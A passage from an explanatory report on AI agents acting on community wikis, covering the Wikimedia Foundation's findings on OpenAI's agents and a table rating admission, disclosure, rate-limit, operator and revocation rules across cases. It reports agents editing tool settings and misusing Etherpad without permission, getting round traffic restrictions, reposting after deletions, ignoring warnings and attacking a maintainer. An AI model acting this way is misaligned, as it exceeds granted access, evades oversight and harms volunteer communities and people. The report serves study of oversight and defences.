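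OpenAI told Reuters that it was carrying out a broader review and had not found other activity as severe or extensive as its agents' breach of Hugging Face, according to a version of the report carried by Euronext. That breach was a cyberattack on a company, so OpenAI's statement does not rule out much less severe activity that could still be a serious problem for a small community, such as thirty edits to a class wiki.

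### The Wikimedia Foundation's findings

These reports prompted the Wikimedia Foundation to search its own records. On 5 October it published its findings about agents it believed OpenAI had operated. Bot Mutiny reports that the Foundation also released a list of the agents' edits. Almost all were the sandbox tests described earlier, and the rest were a few changes to the settings of a citation tool. None appeared on pages that general readers would see.

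Agents also tried and failed to misuse Etherpad, a note-taking tool the Foundation hosts for its community, to fetch data from other websites. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, adds that other agents, probably also OpenAI's, took notes there about their tasks. The Foundation found no sign that the note-taking had led to coordination like that on DseWiki, or that anyone had compromised its systems or data.

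The agents' heaviest activity was reading. They made millions of API requests, crawled millions of pages, and sent hundreds of thousands of queries to Wikidata's query service. The Foundation said this traffic may have contributed to a partial outage of the service in May. Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026), citing the Foundation's incident report, reports that half of outside queries timed out and six servers supplied data more than 20 hours old.

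The agents used the service heavily and may have contributed to the outage, but the findings don't show that the service would have stayed up without them. Hundreds of thousands of queries would matter far more if they arrived within an hour than over several months. Automated traffic from other sources had also been rising since 2024.

Few of the edits needed repair, so most of the burden came from the traffic and the investigation. Selena Deckelmann, the Foundation's chief product and technology officer, said the organisation was already paying for the increased activity, and that agents can shut out human visitors by overloading systems. She was also concerned about the effort needed to investigate the activity and identify who was behind it. Although the Foundation has its own security staff, it did not publish its findings until almost five months after the outage.

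The Wikimedia Foundation wanted AI companies, at a minimum, to run their systems so that non-profit sites can "easily identify and choose how they interact with our services" (Muncaster, 2026, *Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms*). It also wanted OpenAI to acknowledge its responsibility to monitor and prevent such risks. OpenAI did not respond to Greig's request for comment. On the same day, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told Politico that the world should accept some bad things in return for the technology's benefits.

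The Foundation's demand is reasonable, and signed requests could meet part of it. If OpenAI had added signatures in the system that carries its agents' traffic, Wikimedia could have seen in May who was sending the queries. But some of the agents got around restrictions on that traffic, and an agent that bypassed the system could also send requests without a signature.

Better testing before release would address the problem earlier. Bri Frost of the security company Cloud Range told Muncaster that teams should try an agent with vague instructions in a realistic environment, and check whether it respects its permissions and asks a person when a task goes beyond them. Wikipedia's bot trials test for much the same thing, but they begin when an operator applies, and nobody at OpenAI had a reason to apply for agents that were never meant to edit.

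### How the rules fared in each case

In the table, a mechanism worked if it kept an agent out, revealed what the agent was, or stopped it. A mechanism failed if it should have done one of these things and did not. It did not apply if the community had no such mechanism, or if the agent did nothing that would trigger it.

| Case | Admission | Disclosure | Rate limits | Operator responsibility | Revocation |
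| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TomWikiAssist | Failed to keep it out, but gave grounds for the block | Failed until an editor flagged it | Did not apply: no reported excess | Failed: the agent answered for its operator | Worked on Wikipedia, though the agent continued elsewhere |
| HermeneuticMind | Failed | Failed | Did not apply: no reported excess | Failed: the account ignored warnings | Worked against this account |
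| Agent that attacked a maintainer | Worked: he refused its changes | Unclear | Did not apply | Failed to prevent the attack | Did not apply to a post on another site |
| OpenAI's agents on DseWiki | Did not apply: the wiki was open to edits | Failed: names hinted at a company but not at automation | Did not apply: the average pace was slow | Failed for weeks, until OpenAI apparently stopped them | Failed: agents kept posting after deletions |
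| OpenAI's agents on Wikimedia's sites | Failed for the tool settings; some sandbox tests may have been exempt | Failed | Failed to prevent heavy traffic | Failed: the Foundation had to trace the activity itself | Did not apply: the Foundation identified the agents afterwards |
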